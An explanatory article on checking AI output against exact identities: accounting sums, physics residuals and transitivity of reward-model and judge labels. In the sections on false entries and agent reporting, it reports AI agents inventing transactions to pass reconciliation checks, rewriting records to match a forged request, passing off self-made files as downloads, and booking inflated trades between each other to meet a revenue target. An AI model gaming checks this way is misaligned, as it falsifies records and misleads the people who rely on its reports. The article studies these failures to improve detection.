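Company accounts contain many figures that must add up exactly, and a short program can check the sums without any information about the business. *Tev* (2026), a paper on training environments for AI agents, describes a company whose four asset lines, in millions of dollars, are 246, 147, 62 and 732. They must add up to its total assets of 1,187, and total assets must equal liabilities plus equity. The cash on the balance sheet, 246, must match the closing figure on the cash flow statement, and that statement must start from the previous year's closing cash of 256.

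Accounting and physical identities are the strongest constraints available for AI output, because they are exact apart from rounding. A sum that doesn't add up proves an error, provided that the checker can see every figure that belongs in it.

### Checking the accounts of 43 companies

*FINVERBENCH* (Panda, 2026) tested whether language models can find figures that don't add up in real accounts. Panda took annual filings from 43 large American companies and made 1,942 faulty versions by altering one figure in each, usually by between 0.5% and 20%. Fourteen models and a simple program with 15 fixed rules then checked the same sample of 62 faulty and 43 correct sets of statements. The models' instructions listed common relationships to test.

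| Checker | Errors found (of 62) | False alarms (of 43) |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 32 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 62 | 0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 31 | 9 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 41 | 22 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 58 | 32 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54 | 36 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 61 | 41 |
| GPT-4.1 | 62 | 41 |
| Seven others, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 | 62 | 43 |

Nine of the fourteen models flagged at least 95% of the correct statements as erroneous. Seven of those nine flagged every statement, correct or not, so their answers gave no information about which statements contained errors.

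Panda found that 39 of GPT-4.1's 41 false alarms pointed to real differences between the figures shown. In Cisco's accounts, for example, the model added cash, unpaid customer bills and inventory to get $18.2 billion, and flagged a mismatch with total current assets of $35.0 billion. The missing $16.8 billion consisted of other current assets, such as prepaid expenses, which Panda's simplified statements left out.

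The instructions probably caused part of the problem, because they listed simplified sums without warning that some lines might be missing. Panda wrote a version with that warning but did not compare the models on it. Claude Sonnet 4 made no mistakes, while its successor, Sonnet 4.6, flagged everything. This also suggests that the scores depend heavily on how literally a model takes the checklist.

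Stray decimals probably helped Sonnet 4 get its perfect score. Altering a figure by a percentage often produced decimals in statements that otherwise used whole millions, such as when $532 million became $534.66 million, and the model sometimes mentioned them as a reason for suspicion. When Panda rounded the altered figures to whole millions, Sonnet 4 found 49 of the 62 errors (79%), again with no false alarms. This lower score is a better guide to performance on real accounts, where mistakes don't come with stray decimals.

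Rounding also limits what any checker can prove. Three items of $10.4 million add up to $31.2 million, but a statement in whole millions shows 10, 10, 10 and a total of 31. A checker has to tolerate differences of this size, and a 0.5% error in a $100 million line is no larger.

### Lines that the checker cannot see

The fixed rules never raised a false alarm, but they found only 53% of all 1,942 errors. They detected every mismatch between two statements, such as different net incomes on the income and cash flow statements, but only 14% of errors in comparisons between years. With the strictest threshold, the size of an error hardly affected detection, because the program flagged any change to a figure that appeared in a rule and missed changes to all other figures. In the engineers' notation, a figure that appears in no rule has a column of zeros in C.

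Adding rules did not solve this. With 30 rules, the program found every error but also flagged every correct statement, because some of the new rules were false for the data available. One rule required capital expenditure to equal a company's total cash spending on investing, which also includes purchases of other companies. In correct accounts, the two figures could differ by more than 1,000%.

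Panda calls the resulting limit a *noise floor*. A missing line has the same effect as an unmetered pipe in a chemical plant. If the statement doesn't show Cisco's other current assets, a $1 billion error in inventory can't be distinguished from a $1 billion difference in those assets. Checking the sum then detects only errors that push the visible items above the total, because the hidden items would have to be negative to make up the difference, and they normally aren't.

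In 119 of the faulty versions (6%), the altered figure was missing from the text a model would read. The visible statement was therefore identical to the correct one, and no checker could have told them apart. Panda labelled these cases "not enough information" and left them out of the scores. A user can reduce the number of undetectable errors by supplying the full filing, which includes the omitted items and so makes the sum exact.

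The test is easier than real auditing in one respect. Some companies do not report total liabilities, so Panda calculated them as assets minus equity before altering a figure. An error introduced afterwards breaks the balance, but one already in the company's figure for assets would carry over into the calculated liabilities, and the books would still balance.

### A balance sheet and the entries behind it

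Accountants use invoices and bank statements to record each transaction as a *journal entry* with equal debits and credits. The closing balance sheet must equal the opening balances plus all the entries. If a firm opens with £1,000 in cash, and its entries add £500 and subtract £300, the closing balance sheet must show £1,200 in cash. This is a hard constraint on a model that writes both the entries and the balance sheet.

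Tumpati, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *FinBalance*, gave six models bundles of documents from invented businesses and asked for accounting entries and a balance sheet. For the 480 bundles without contradictions, the researchers checked the model's stated balance sheet, and one that a program calculated from the model's entries, against the correct balance sheet. For DeepSeek Chat, the stated balance sheet was right in 7% of cases and the calculated one in 47%. Three other models had gaps of 26 to 31 percentage points.

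The likely reason is that these models recorded many transactions correctly but added them up badly. When the program gave a model the gap between each section of its balance sheet and its own entries, but not the right answer, the share of correct balance sheets rose by 30 to 33 percentage points for the three models tested. With Gemini 3 Flash, one revision using this feedback repaired 84% of the cases where the entries were right but the balance sheet was wrong. Choosing the most consistent of three fresh attempts repaired only 29%.

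A small gap did not always indicate good work. GPT-5's stated and calculated balance sheets were equally accurate, at about 46%, which was the best result for stated balance sheets. Grok-4.3 also had a smaller gap than most, but it supplied only 40% of the expected entries. A transaction that is missing from both the entries and the balance sheet leaves no residual.

The feedback also did some harm. Another 230 bundles contained a deliberate contradiction, such as an invoice with a wrong total, and the correct response was to identify it and produce no balance sheet. Given feedback about mismatched totals, Claude Haiku 4.5 identified the right contradiction 52 percentage points less often, Qwen 3 235B 17 points less often and Gemini 3 Flash 13 points less often. This part of the experiment used only 23 contradictory bundles, so the two smaller drops amount to four and three cases. Tumpati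 and colleagues think the feedback steered the models towards making the figures agree when they should have questioned the documents.

### Errors that leave the books in balance

Many bookkeeping mistakes can't be caught by checking totals. In *Crypto Accounting Bench* (2026), models used a wrong account in 2,328 of 4,248 attempts and a wrong amount in only 198. If a model books a laptop as advertising, debits still equal credits. *Bank-World* (2026) describes two attempts by a Grok model to divide $40,000 in cash among three people. Both paid out exactly $40,000, but one overlooked the effect of a debt and gave one person $165 too much and the others $96.25 and $68.75 too little.

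In *Priced, not passed*, Theodoro and Theodoro (2026) tested whether such faults could be detected. They generated a year of accounts for invented Brazilian companies, planted faults, and recalculated the later statements so that the books usually stayed consistent. Some faults, such as duplicate postings, broke a rule that a program could check. Others needed a judgement about substance, such as whether a business expense was really personal. Across 30 companies, a rule-based program found 28 of the 30 faults of the first kind and none of the second, for which it had no rules. The better of two AI agents found 58% of both. This figure may overstate the agent's ability, because it could open a file that contained hints about the faults.

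The researchers later added scanned source documents, which provided evidence from outside the ledger. With clean scans, a program that read them and applied a few more fixed rules left an expected cost of 108 reais per company in fines and wasted work, compared with 5,699 for the best agent. The program's advantage shrank as the scans became harder to read.

### Physical laws as a check on simulations

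Engineers increasingly use neural networks to predict airflow, heat or the behaviour of plasma, because conventional simulation is slow. A network can produce a plausible prediction that breaks the laws of physics. Those laws take the form of equations that link the values at neighbouring points and moments, so a program can insert the prediction into the equations and calculate how far they are from being satisfied. The program needs no reference solution to calculate this amount, which is called the residual.

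A uniform metal rod with no heat source is held at 0 degrees at one end and 100 at the other. Once the temperatures settle, each inner point must be at the average temperature of the points an equal distance to either side, so five evenly spaced points should read 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100. If a network instead predicts 0, 25, 60, 75 and 100, we can check each inner point by adding its neighbours' values and subtracting twice its own. The resulting residuals are 10, −20 and 10. The largest is at the point with the wrong temperature, but the residuals are also nonzero at the two points next to it, where the predictions are correct.

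If the network instead predicts 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100, all three residuals are zero. The prediction satisfies the heat equation but describes a rod whose cold end is at 20 degrees. Any evenly spaced set of temperatures would pass. The trusted quantities are the temperatures at the two ends, called *boundary conditions*, and the check has to include them to find this error.

Gopakumar, Gray and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Physics-Informed Uncertainty Quantification*, turned the residual into a test with a known pass rate. They used *conformal prediction*, which sets a threshold from the scores of past predictions. The score is usually the distance from a known right answer, but they used the residual instead, so they needed no right answers. With 99 past predictions and a target of 90%, the threshold is the 90th smallest score. If the next prediction comes from the same source as the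 past ones, its score will be no higher than the threshold at least 90% of the time.

They applied the test to several equations and to models of plasma in fusion reactors. On the wave equation, the prediction looked accurate, but the residual revealed noise in regions that should have been still. A user could rerun cases with unusually large residuals on a slower conventional simulator.

However, the 90% describes the network's residuals, not its distance from the true solution. If every prediction were poor, about 90% would still pass, because the threshold comes from the same network's output. Gopakumar and colleagues also leave boundary conditions out of their main score. A network that predicted no motion would satisfy the wave equation exactly, and only a comparison with the given starting state would reveal the error.

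Jabbary and Ghanavati (2026), in *NeuroForge*, measured how closely the residual follows the real error in simulations of airflow around aircraft wings with known reference solutions. The rank correlation between residual and error averaged 0.61 with a strong network. It was 0.40 with a weaker network and 0.85 with a third, whose errors varied so widely that they were easier to rank. A random prediction from the worst tenth by error had a larger residual than a random prediction from the rest about 90% of the time. Discarding the tenth of predictions with the largest residuals gave about two thirds of the improvement that discarding the worst tenth would have given.

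The residual worked much less well as a target. Jabbary and Ghanavati trained a second network to correct the first. With more rounds of correction, one measure of the error fell from 3.92 to 2.29 while the residual rose from 0.11 to 0.62. Their explanation is that a program can check the equations only approximately. On a limited grid, even the reference solution has a residual above zero, so pushing the residual towards zero can move a prediction away from the reference. Some errors also leave the calculated residual unchanged, like the undetectable errors in a chemical plant.

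Bounding the error itself requires some known answers. *Physics-Informed Conformal Prediction* (2026) gives each prediction an error band of ±q(1 + λ|R|), where R is the residual and λ sets how much the residual widens the band. Because q comes from comparing earlier predictions with reference solutions, the band is for the error in the solution, but someone has to run the slow simulator often enough to set q.

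### Closing the gap with a false entry

A neural network that predicts airflow has no control over the equation used to check it, but a bookkeeping agent can add entries to the ledger until the check passes.

In July 2025 the New York company Penrose published AccountingBench, a test in which language models kept the books of a real software company for a year. According to Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won’t replace you (yet)* (2025), the strongest models' balances were typically within 1% of a human accountant's after the first month. Later the balances were off by more than 15%, or about half a million dollars.

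The models still kept passing the reconciliation checks, which compare the books with outside balances such as the bank's. In a passage quoted in a discussion on frontpage, Penrose says they did this by "inventing false transactions or pulling in unrelated ones", which the instructions had explicitly forbidden.

Suppose a firm starts March with £10,000 in the bank and an unpaid customer invoice for £5,400. The customer pays only £4,500, and the firm pays £1,200 in rent. The agent assumes the customer paid in full, so its cash balance is £900 higher than the bank's. Unable to find the mistake, it invents a £900 purchase of office supplies to make the balances match.

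| | Bank statement | Ledger before the false entry | Ledger after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening balance | £10,000 | £10,000 | £10,000 |
| Customer payment | +£4,500 | +£5,400 | +£5,400 |
| Rent | −£1,200 | −£1,200 | −£1,200 |
| Office supplies | none | none | −£900 |
| Closing balance | £13,300 | £14,200 | £13,300 |

The closing balances and everything else in the books now agree. If the firm has no debts, correct accounts would show assets of £14,200 (£13,300 in cash and £900 that the customer still owes) and equity of the same amount. The agent's accounts show £13,300 for both, because the invented purchase reduced equity by £900. The accounts overstate the firm's March loss by £900, and nobody will ask the customer for the rest of the money. The false entry added a second error to the ledger and removed the £900 residual that pointed to the first.

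The bank's list of individual transactions would expose both, because it shows a receipt of £4,500 and no payment of £900. The original check used only the last line of the bank statement, which the agent could match by adjusting its own entries. The customer could also confirm that it still owes £900. A Journal of Accountancy article on fictitious sales notes that auditors might discover them by phoning the supposed customers.

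An invoice for the office supplies would be weaker evidence if the agent could create it itself. FIU-Nederland's *Forgery* describes a criminal who took money from investors and used false invoices to make his financial records look accurate.

Using a real but unrelated transaction is harder to spot. Suppose the agent fills the gap with a real £900 payment that left the account in April. When it does April's books, it can either leave the payment out, which puts the ledger £900 above the bank again, or record it a second time. To prevent this, a checker has to match every line on the bank statement with exactly one entry of the same date and amount.

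Line-by-line comparison can be precise when the outside record is complete. *The Two-Ledger Model* (2026) compares a company's own log of its AI usage with the provider's bill. In a simulation with a 3% overcharge planted on one item, the comparison found the exact amount and flagged no other items.

### Do agents report a mismatch?

Later tests have found similar behaviour outside bookkeeping. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) gave 11 agents tasks they could not complete, for instance because a download failed. Agents often guessed, or switched to another source without mentioning it. Several created a file themselves and presented it as the download.

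*You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) describes the closest later parallel to AccountingBench. An agent received a forged email requesting a change to the exchange rate on a payment, from 1.0850 to 1.0650. The signed agreement supported only the original rate, and the model Hy3 correctly left the ledger alone at first. An automatic check then rejected its work because the requested reconciliation was incomplete. Hy3 then rebooked the payment at the forged rate and rewrote the supporting records to match. Another model, Qwen-3.8-Max, put the request on hold and left the ledger unchanged. Across all tests with this type of completion check, agents took damaging actions in 44% of runs.

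Such a check rewards the agent for closing the gap but not for reporting it. *Is Your Agent Playing Dead?* (2026), by researchers at JPMorgan, finds that agents fabricate answers when no honest response would satisfy all their rules. An agent is in that position when it must make the books match, is forbidden to invent entries and cannot find the error. One remedy is to accept an unexplained difference as a valid result, as statistical offices do when they publish the discrepancy. *OfficeTown* (2026) includes a reconciliation task of this kind, in which the agent has to explain unresolved differences and name the evidence needed before anyone adjusts the books.

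Agents seem to leave things out far more often than they make false claims. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) applied a rule-based check to 3,120 simulated banking conversations and found that in only 0.1% did an agent explicitly claim to have completed an action it had not carried out. *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (2026) gave smaller models two conflicting sources. The model disclosed nothing about the conflict in 89% of 1,383 runs, named it in 5.1%, and stopped to ask in 5.9%. This is weak evidence of concealment, however, because most runs ended with a software command and almost none of those included any text. Requiring a written note with every adjustment would at least give the agent a place to mention the problem.

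A false report may also be a mistake. In *FIDES-Live* (2026), a trading agent reported its cash and holdings correctly and stated that it had placed no orders, but it gave the number of completed orders as two, although the outside order list was empty. In another report the number was 1,584,655,368, which is unlikely to be an attempt to deceive. Comparing each figure with the outside record caught both errors and would have caught deliberate ones too.

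### When both firms' books agree

A trading partner's records are normally independent evidence, as in foreign trade statistics, but two firms can arrange for their books to agree. In *CoffeeBench*, Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues (2026) had AI agents run competing coffee companies in a simulated market. They told two coffee roasters that the board would replace them if they missed a revenue target, and that no other measure mattered.

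In all three runs where GPT-6 Astra ran both roasters, they sold each other 30 kilograms of coffee at $1,000 a kilogram, about 60 times the market price, and each booked $30,000 of revenue. The sales really took place in the simulation, so both ledgers balanced and matched each other. When GPT-6 Astra ran only one roaster, Kimi K3.1 Pro as its rival joined such a trade in all three runs, Gemini 3.8 Flash joined in two of three, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 refused every time. Without a target, none of the models tested traded with the rival roaster. Adding a one-sentence audit warning or fraud ban to the instructions also stopped the inflated trades.

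Exposing such a trade requires a price that the two firms do not control. Sugiura and colleagues tested this in runs with a profit target. Each GPT-6 Astra roaster sold the other a kilogram of coffee, which had cost about $7, for $12,000. It booked the sale as profit and kept the kilogram it had bought on its books at $12,000. When the researchers revalued all stock at the end of the run, using recent market prices that excluded trades between firms that had sold to each other, inflated trades fell from three runs in three to one in three. The agents instead stopped selling specialty coffee to shops before the end of the run and sold it to each other at the highest price the revaluation allowed.

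## Transitivity and agreement in reward labels

Developers train chatbots partly on reward labels, in which a person or another model judges which of two answers to the same request is better. Nobody can look up which of two condolence letters is kinder, so reward labels can't be checked against exact identities as accounts can, but they can still contradict one another.

Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, describe the usual procedure. Developers collect many labels and fit a *reward model*, a network that gives every answer y a score r(y). Under the standard Bradley–Terry model, the probability that a judge prefers y to another answer y′ is

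P(y beats y′) = exp(r(y)) / (exp(r(y)) + exp(r(y′)))

The probability depends only on the difference between the two scores. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 2 gives 88%. The developers then adjust the chatbot to give answers that score highly, while limiting how far it moves from its earlier behaviour.

Some developers skip the reward model and have a judge model compare the chatbot's answers during training. *Voting with the Graph* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a common version in which the chatbot writes several answers to each question, the judge compares every pair, and each answer's share of wins becomes its reward. Evaluators use the same kind of label to rank rival models.

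Giving each answer a single score forces the preferences to be transitive. If A scores higher than B and B higher than C, A must score higher than C. No set of scores can fit a judge whose preferences form a cycle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. Liu, Long and colleagues prove that if the majority's preferences contain no ties and no cycles, some set of scores puts every pair in the order that the majority prefers.

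A judge that scores each answer separately, say from 1 to 9, can never produce a cycle, whether or not its scores are accurate. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) tested both separate scoring and pairwise comparison on RewardBench, a set of answer pairs with known preferences. At its best settings, GPT-4o was right in 90.5% of cases when it compared two answers and 88.0% when it scored them separately. The much smaller Llama 3.1 8B did better with separate scoring, at 79.3% against 74.2% for comparison.

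### Score differences around a loop

Some judges also state how much better an answer is. Suppose a judge reports that A beats B by 2 points, B beats C by 1, and A beats C by 1. These labels contain no cycle, since they all fit the order A, B, C. But if each answer has one true score, the margins cannot all be right, because the first two imply that A beats C by 3.

Let s be an answer's true score. Around the loop from A to B to C and back to A, the differences must satisfy

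(s_A − s_B) + (s_B − s_C) + (s_C − s_A) = 0

because every score appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The judge's labels give 2 + 1 − 1 = 2, so the residual is 2. Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2010), in *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory*, point out that exchange rates obey the same rule. Someone who changes pounds into dollars, dollars into euros and euros back into pounds should end up with the original sum, apart from fees. Taking logarithms turns the product of the three rates into a sum that must be zero.

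If the three labels are equally reliable, reconciliation changes each by 2/3, so A beats B by 4/3, B beats C by 1/3, and A beats C by 5/3. These margins add up correctly, but they don't show which label was wrong, just as a single balance in a plant doesn't show which meter is wrong. Changing only one label would also make the three consistent: A and B could be equally good, C could beat B by 1, or A could beat C by 3.

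If a judge compares every pair among n answers, there are (n − 1)(n − 2)/2 independent loops, which is 1 for three answers, 3 for four and 21 for eight. With a fourth answer D, a mistake in the A–B label disturbs the loop through A, B and C and the loop through A, B and D, but not the loop through A, C and D. The two disturbed loops share only the A–B label, which points to it as the faulty one.

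Most judges only name a winner, but a tester can ask for each verdict many times and use the win rates to estimate the size of each preference. Jiang and colleagues list the logarithm of the odds as one way to do this, which matches the Bradley–Terry formula. Under this formula, a judge that picks A over B 88% of the time and B over C 73% of the time should pick A over C about 95% of the time.

When each pair gets only one verdict, a transitivity check misses many mistakes. Suppose the true order is A, B, C and the judge gets one of the three verdicts wrong. If it prefers B to A, the verdicts fit the order B, A, C, and if it prefers C to B, they fit A, C, B. Only a wrong verdict on A and C creates a cycle. With four answers, three of the six possible single mistakes go undetected, all between neighbours in the true order.

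### Splitting labels into a ranking and a loop error

Jiang and colleagues' method, HodgeRank, finds the scores that come closest to the labels. If xᵢⱼ is the reported lead of answer i over answer j and wᵢⱼ is the number of times judges compared them, it minimises

Σ wᵢⱼ (xᵢⱼ − (sᵢ − sⱼ))²

This is the same weighted least squares method that the engineers use, but the constraints come from loops instead of balances. It splits the labels into a part that a ranking explains and a part made up only of loops.

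In the example, the leads of A over B, B over C and C over A are (2, 1, −1). HodgeRank splits them into a ranking part, (4/3, 1/3, −5/3), and a loop part, (2/3, 2/3, 2/3). The ranking part corresponds to scores of 1 for A, −1/3 for B and −2/3 for C. In the loop part, each answer beats the next by the same amount, as in rock-paper-scissors. The sums of squared leads in the two parts add up to the sum for the original labels (14/3 + 4/3 = 6), so the loop part accounts for 22% of the total. Jiang and colleagues treat this share as a certificate of the ranking's reliability. If the share is large, no ranking describes the labels well.

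If judges have compared every pair, checking loops of three is enough, because any longer loop is a combination of these. When comparisons are missing, an inconsistency can show up only in a longer loop. Suppose a judge compares only A with B, B with C, C with D and D with A, and prefers the first of each pair by 1 point. No three answers form a complete loop, but the differences around the loop of four add up to 4 when they should add up to zero. HodgeRank reports such errors separately from those in loops of three.

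The distinction helps show which parts of a ranking to trust. When most of the error lies in loops of three, the order of close neighbours is doubtful, but the broad order may still be sound. Jiang and colleagues imagine gourmets who cannot agree on how to rank hamburgers, hot dogs and pizza, or caviar, foie gras and truffles, but nearly all prefer anything in the second group to anything in the first.

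### Biases that cancel around every loop

Suppose a judge likes long answers and adds one point for every 100 words.

| Answer | True quality | Words | Length bonus | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 100 | 1 | 4 |
| B | 1 | 200 | 2 | 3 |
| C | 0 | 500 | 5 | 5 |

The judge scores A above B by 1, C above B by 2 and C above A by 1. The signed margins from A to B to C and back to A sum to 1 − 2 + 1 = 0, so the labels are consistent, even though C, which the judge ranks first, is the worst answer.

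Any bias that adds a fixed bonus b to an answer in every comparison, such as a preference for a confident tone or flattery, cancels in the same way. The reported lead of A over B becomes (s_A + b_A) − (s_B + b_B), and around a loop each score and each bonus appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Checking for cycles cannot detect these errors, however many answers the judge compares. Even a judge that looked only at length would never produce a cycle. This gap is serious because a chatbot trained on such labels learns to write longer answers. To find the bias, a tester needs a comparison whose result is known in advance, such as an answer against the same answer padded with repetition.

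A judge's bias towards the first answer is easier to detect, because the bonus depends on position rather than on the answer. If the judge adds h points to the first answer, A's reported lead is s_A − s_B + h when A comes first, and B's is s_B − s_A + h when B comes first. The two leads should sum to zero, but they sum to 2h. Half their difference is s_A − s_B, the lead without the bonus. Wang and colleagues therefore ask their judges in both orders and average the results.

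Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, measured how often swapping the order of two items changes the verdict. Six fairly small models compared 200 school texts for readability and 200 student essays for quality. Five gave the same verdict in both orders for 73% to 84% of pairs. The sixth, Gemma 3 4B, did so for only 22% of the text pairs and 34% of the essay pairs. The direction of the bias could also change with the task. When the order changed GPT-5.4 mini's verdict, the model had favoured the first item in 97% of readability cases and the second item in 97% of essay cases. A correction based on one task would therefore have made its verdicts on the other worse.

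Most of these reversals did little harm to the final ranking. On readability, GPT-5.4 mini kept its verdict for 96% of the pairs that teachers had rated furthest apart, but only 66% of the closest pairs, where either verdict is nearly right. Gemma 3 4B was far less consistent than GPT-5.4 nano, yet their rankings correlated almost equally well with the teachers' (0.68 and 0.69). Across the 12 combinations of judge and task, the accuracy of the ranking correlated at 0.90 with consistency on the pairs furthest apart, compared with 0.56 for consistency on all pairs. But a tester needs human ratings, or some substitute, to know which pairs are far apart.

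### How often model judges produce cycles

A judge that tossed a coin for every verdict would produce a cycle in a quarter of all groups of three answers, and at least one cycle in 62.5% of groups of four. Model judges do much better than that. Liu, Zhang and colleagues gave several models questions with four candidate answers each and counted the share of questions with at least one cycle. It ranged from 5.0% for GPT-5.2 to 8.2% for DeepSeek-V3.2. (One passage of their paper gives 6.7% as the maximum, which the DeepSeek figure contradicts.)

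A low cycle rate did not mean an accurate judge. With Qwen3 32B as the judge, they tried several sets of instructions:

| Instructions | Verdicts that match the known preference | Questions with a cycle |
|---|---|---|
| P2 | 85.7% | 6.7% |
| P5 | 84.2% | 6.3% |
| P3 | 82.0% | 5.7% |
| P4 | 76.8% | 2.3% |

The judge produced more cycles under instructions that made it more accurate. Liu, Zhang and colleagues explain that cautious instructions lead to more ties, which their definition excludes from cycles. A developer who chose the instructions with the fewest cycles would have chosen the least accurate ones.

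The same figures suggest that most of the judge's mistakes are not random. With the P2 instructions, 14.3% of its verdicts were wrong. If it had made mistakes independently at that rate in all six comparisons, about 34% of the questions would have contained a cycle. Even if it had made mistakes only in comparisons involving the best answer, about a quarter would have. Ties would lower these estimates somewhat, but they would remain well above the observed 6.7%. Most of the wrong verdicts must therefore be compatible with one another, as they would be if the judge consistently overrated some answers.

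Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, looked at how cycles are spread across documents. Four models compared eight summaries of each of 30 articles on coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. Cycles appeared in 0.8% to 4.1% of the groups of three summaries, but 33% to 67% of the articles had at least one. Eight summaries form 56 groups of three, so even a rare event has many chances to occur in each article. The uneven distribution of cycles across articles is more informative. On coherence, Mistral Small 3.1 produced no cycles for half of the articles, but for one article it produced cycles in 17 of the 56 groups, more than random choices would produce on average.

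Cycles were most widespread for fluency, on which the summaries hardly differed. This fits Brocai and Becker's finding that judges are least consistent on close pairs. Violation rates may also vary between studies partly because some compare answers of more similar quality, and partly because studies count violations differently. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a collection of preferences between long answers, reports violation rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama 4 and 15.3% for Gemini 2.5, but it treats some groups of three as untestable.

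A low rate of cycles doesn't guarantee that a model's ranking will match the human one. About 96% of Mistral Small's groups of three were free of cycles on coherence, yet its overall ranking of the eight summarising systems had almost no correlation with the human ranking (0.07, which corresponds to agreeing on 15 of 28 pairs). GPT-4o mini's ranking agreed with the human one on 24 pairs.

### Removing the labels that cause cycles

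Several groups have tried to improve labels by removing those that are part of cycles. Suppose the true order is A, B, C, D and a judge gets every pair right except that it prefers D to A. This creates two three-item cycles, one among A, B and D and the other among A, C and D. The wrong verdict is the natural one to discard because it is in both cycles, while every other verdict is in at most one.

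Liu, Zhang and colleagues use a fast approximation of this idea. They rank the answers in an order that fits most of the verdicts, delete the verdicts that contradict it, and reward each answer by its remaining wins minus its remaining losses. In simulations with 8 to 12 answers, 85% of the deleted verdicts were wrong, compared with 20% if verdicts had been deleted at random. However, the simulated mistakes were all random and independent. If the judge gave longer answers a fixed bonus, the method would keep the biased verdicts because they agree with one another, and might delete a correct verdict that contradicts them.

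Before training, Qwen3 14B scored 49.1 on Arena-Hard, a test of difficult user requests. It scored 52.9 after training with these rewards, 52.5 with HodgeRank scores as the reward, and 51.6 with each answer's share of wins as the reward. The gain of 1.3 over share of wins is about twice its standard error over five training runs, so it may be partly luck. Another model, GPT-4.1, graded the test and may share some of the training judge's biases.

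*ELSPR* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) filtered the labels used to train a judge. Qwen2.5-Max compared answers from 14 models, with each pair shown in both orders. The researchers then removed about a fifth of its labels because they conflicted with the most plausible ranking within an inconsistent group of answers. When they trained a small model, Qwen2.5 7B, as the judge, 64.3% of answers fell in an inconsistent group after training on the full set, compared with 50.5% after training on the filtered set. Removing a random fifth of the labels made almost no difference, so the choice of labels mattered. These percentages are far higher than the cycle rates above because they count every answer in an inconsistent group and include inconsistencies that involve ties.

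Agreement with human annotators rose only slightly, from 66.5% to 67.1%. The room for improvement was limited, since annotators agree with one another only about 66% of the time on such questions. Training made the small filtered judge much more consistent than its teacher, Qwen2.5-Max, which had 68.0% of its answers in inconsistent groups, but the judge still agreed with people slightly less often than Qwen2.5-Max did (68.9%).

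Gupta and Kumar repaired rankings instead of training data. They reversed the smallest number of verdicts needed to remove every cycle, then compared the new ranking with the human ranking on coherence. Agreement improved for one of the four judges, fell for another and stayed the same for the other two. They conclude that cycles are more useful for finding articles that a person should review than for repairing the ranking automatically.

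### Cycles without mistakes

A cycle may also reflect real preferences. Suppose three annotators rank three answers as follows:

| Annotator | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Two of the three annotators prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The majority verdicts form a *Condorcet cycle*, even though every annotator has a consistent ranking and reported it correctly. Deleting one of these verdicts would discard an accurate report of what most annotators prefer.

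Such cycles need not be rare. Liu, Long and colleagues calculate that when annotators rank three answers, about 6% of the possible mixtures of rankings produce a cycle. They also prove that if at least three annotators rank the answers at random, the probability of a cycle approaches 100% as the number of answers grows. This holds even if some answers are more popular than others, as long as the differences in popularity stay within fixed limits. Real opinions are less random, but a chatbot can write an almost unlimited number of answers, many of them about equally good.

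Developers can often tell the two kinds of cycle apart by checking each annotator's labels before pooling them. In the example, each annotator's labels are consistent and only the pooled labels form a cycle, so the disagreement is between people. If an individual annotator's labels form a cycle, a mistake is more likely, though a person who weighs several criteria may have preferences that really are cyclic.

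The same could be true of a model judge. The P2 instructions told the judge to weigh five criteria, with 30% for factual accuracy and 10% for handling ambiguity. A judge that applied these weights exactly would give each answer one total and could not produce a cycle, but a judge whose weights varied from pair to pair could. As its title indicates, *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) supports the idea that one ranking does not capture all of a model's preferences.

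In contrast, Brocai and Becker found almost no full cycles when they counted a verdict as a tie if it changed with the order of the two texts. The share of groups with a full cycle then rounded to 0.0% for every judge on both tasks. In most of the remaining inconsistent groups, the judge could not separate A from B or B from C but preferred A to C, which is reasonable if two small differences add up to a noticeable one. Each task asked for a single overall judgement, so cycles may be more persistent where criteria conflict. A tester can check whether a cycle is real by repeating the comparisons, since a real cycle should return and one that comes from close calls should often disappear.

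A real cycle shows that a single reward score cannot represent the preferences. This may do no harm if the cycle is among three poor answers and a fourth beats them all. But Liu, Long and colleagues prove that, under the same assumptions about random rankings, an answer that beats all others becomes unlikely as the number of answers grows. One alternative, *Nash learning from human feedback*, drops the score and trains a chatbot so that no rival's answers would be preferred to its own more than half the time. For the three annotators above, the chatbot would give each answer a third of the time.

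### An alarm for judges that disagree

A judge can be perfectly transitive and still wrong, so developers also compare judges with one another. If two judges disagree about a comparison that has a right answer, at least one of them is wrong. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) extends this to a whole test. The user sets a required accuracy, such as 70%, for each type of verdict. Each judge must then have chosen answer A in at least 70% of the comparisons where A is truly better, and the same applies to B and to ties. A program checks every possible answer key to see whether all the judges could have met the requirement. If no key allows this, the user can conclude that at least one judge has failed the requirement, without knowing the right answers.

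The example uses 25 comparisons from MT-Bench, a benchmark of chatbot answers, with verdicts from GPT-4 and the benchmark's authors. The program needs only the number of comparisons of each type in the key. The longer paper, *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety* (2025), explains that these numbers have 351 possible combinations. The table shows the two judges' votes and the largest number of each type that the key could contain if both judges met the requirement.

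| | A better | B better | Tie | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's votes | 5 | 10 | 10 | 25 |
| The authors' votes | 4 | 18 | 3 | 25 |
| Largest possible number at 70% | 5 | 14 | 4 | 23 |
| Largest possible number at 50% | 8 | 20 | 6 | 34 |

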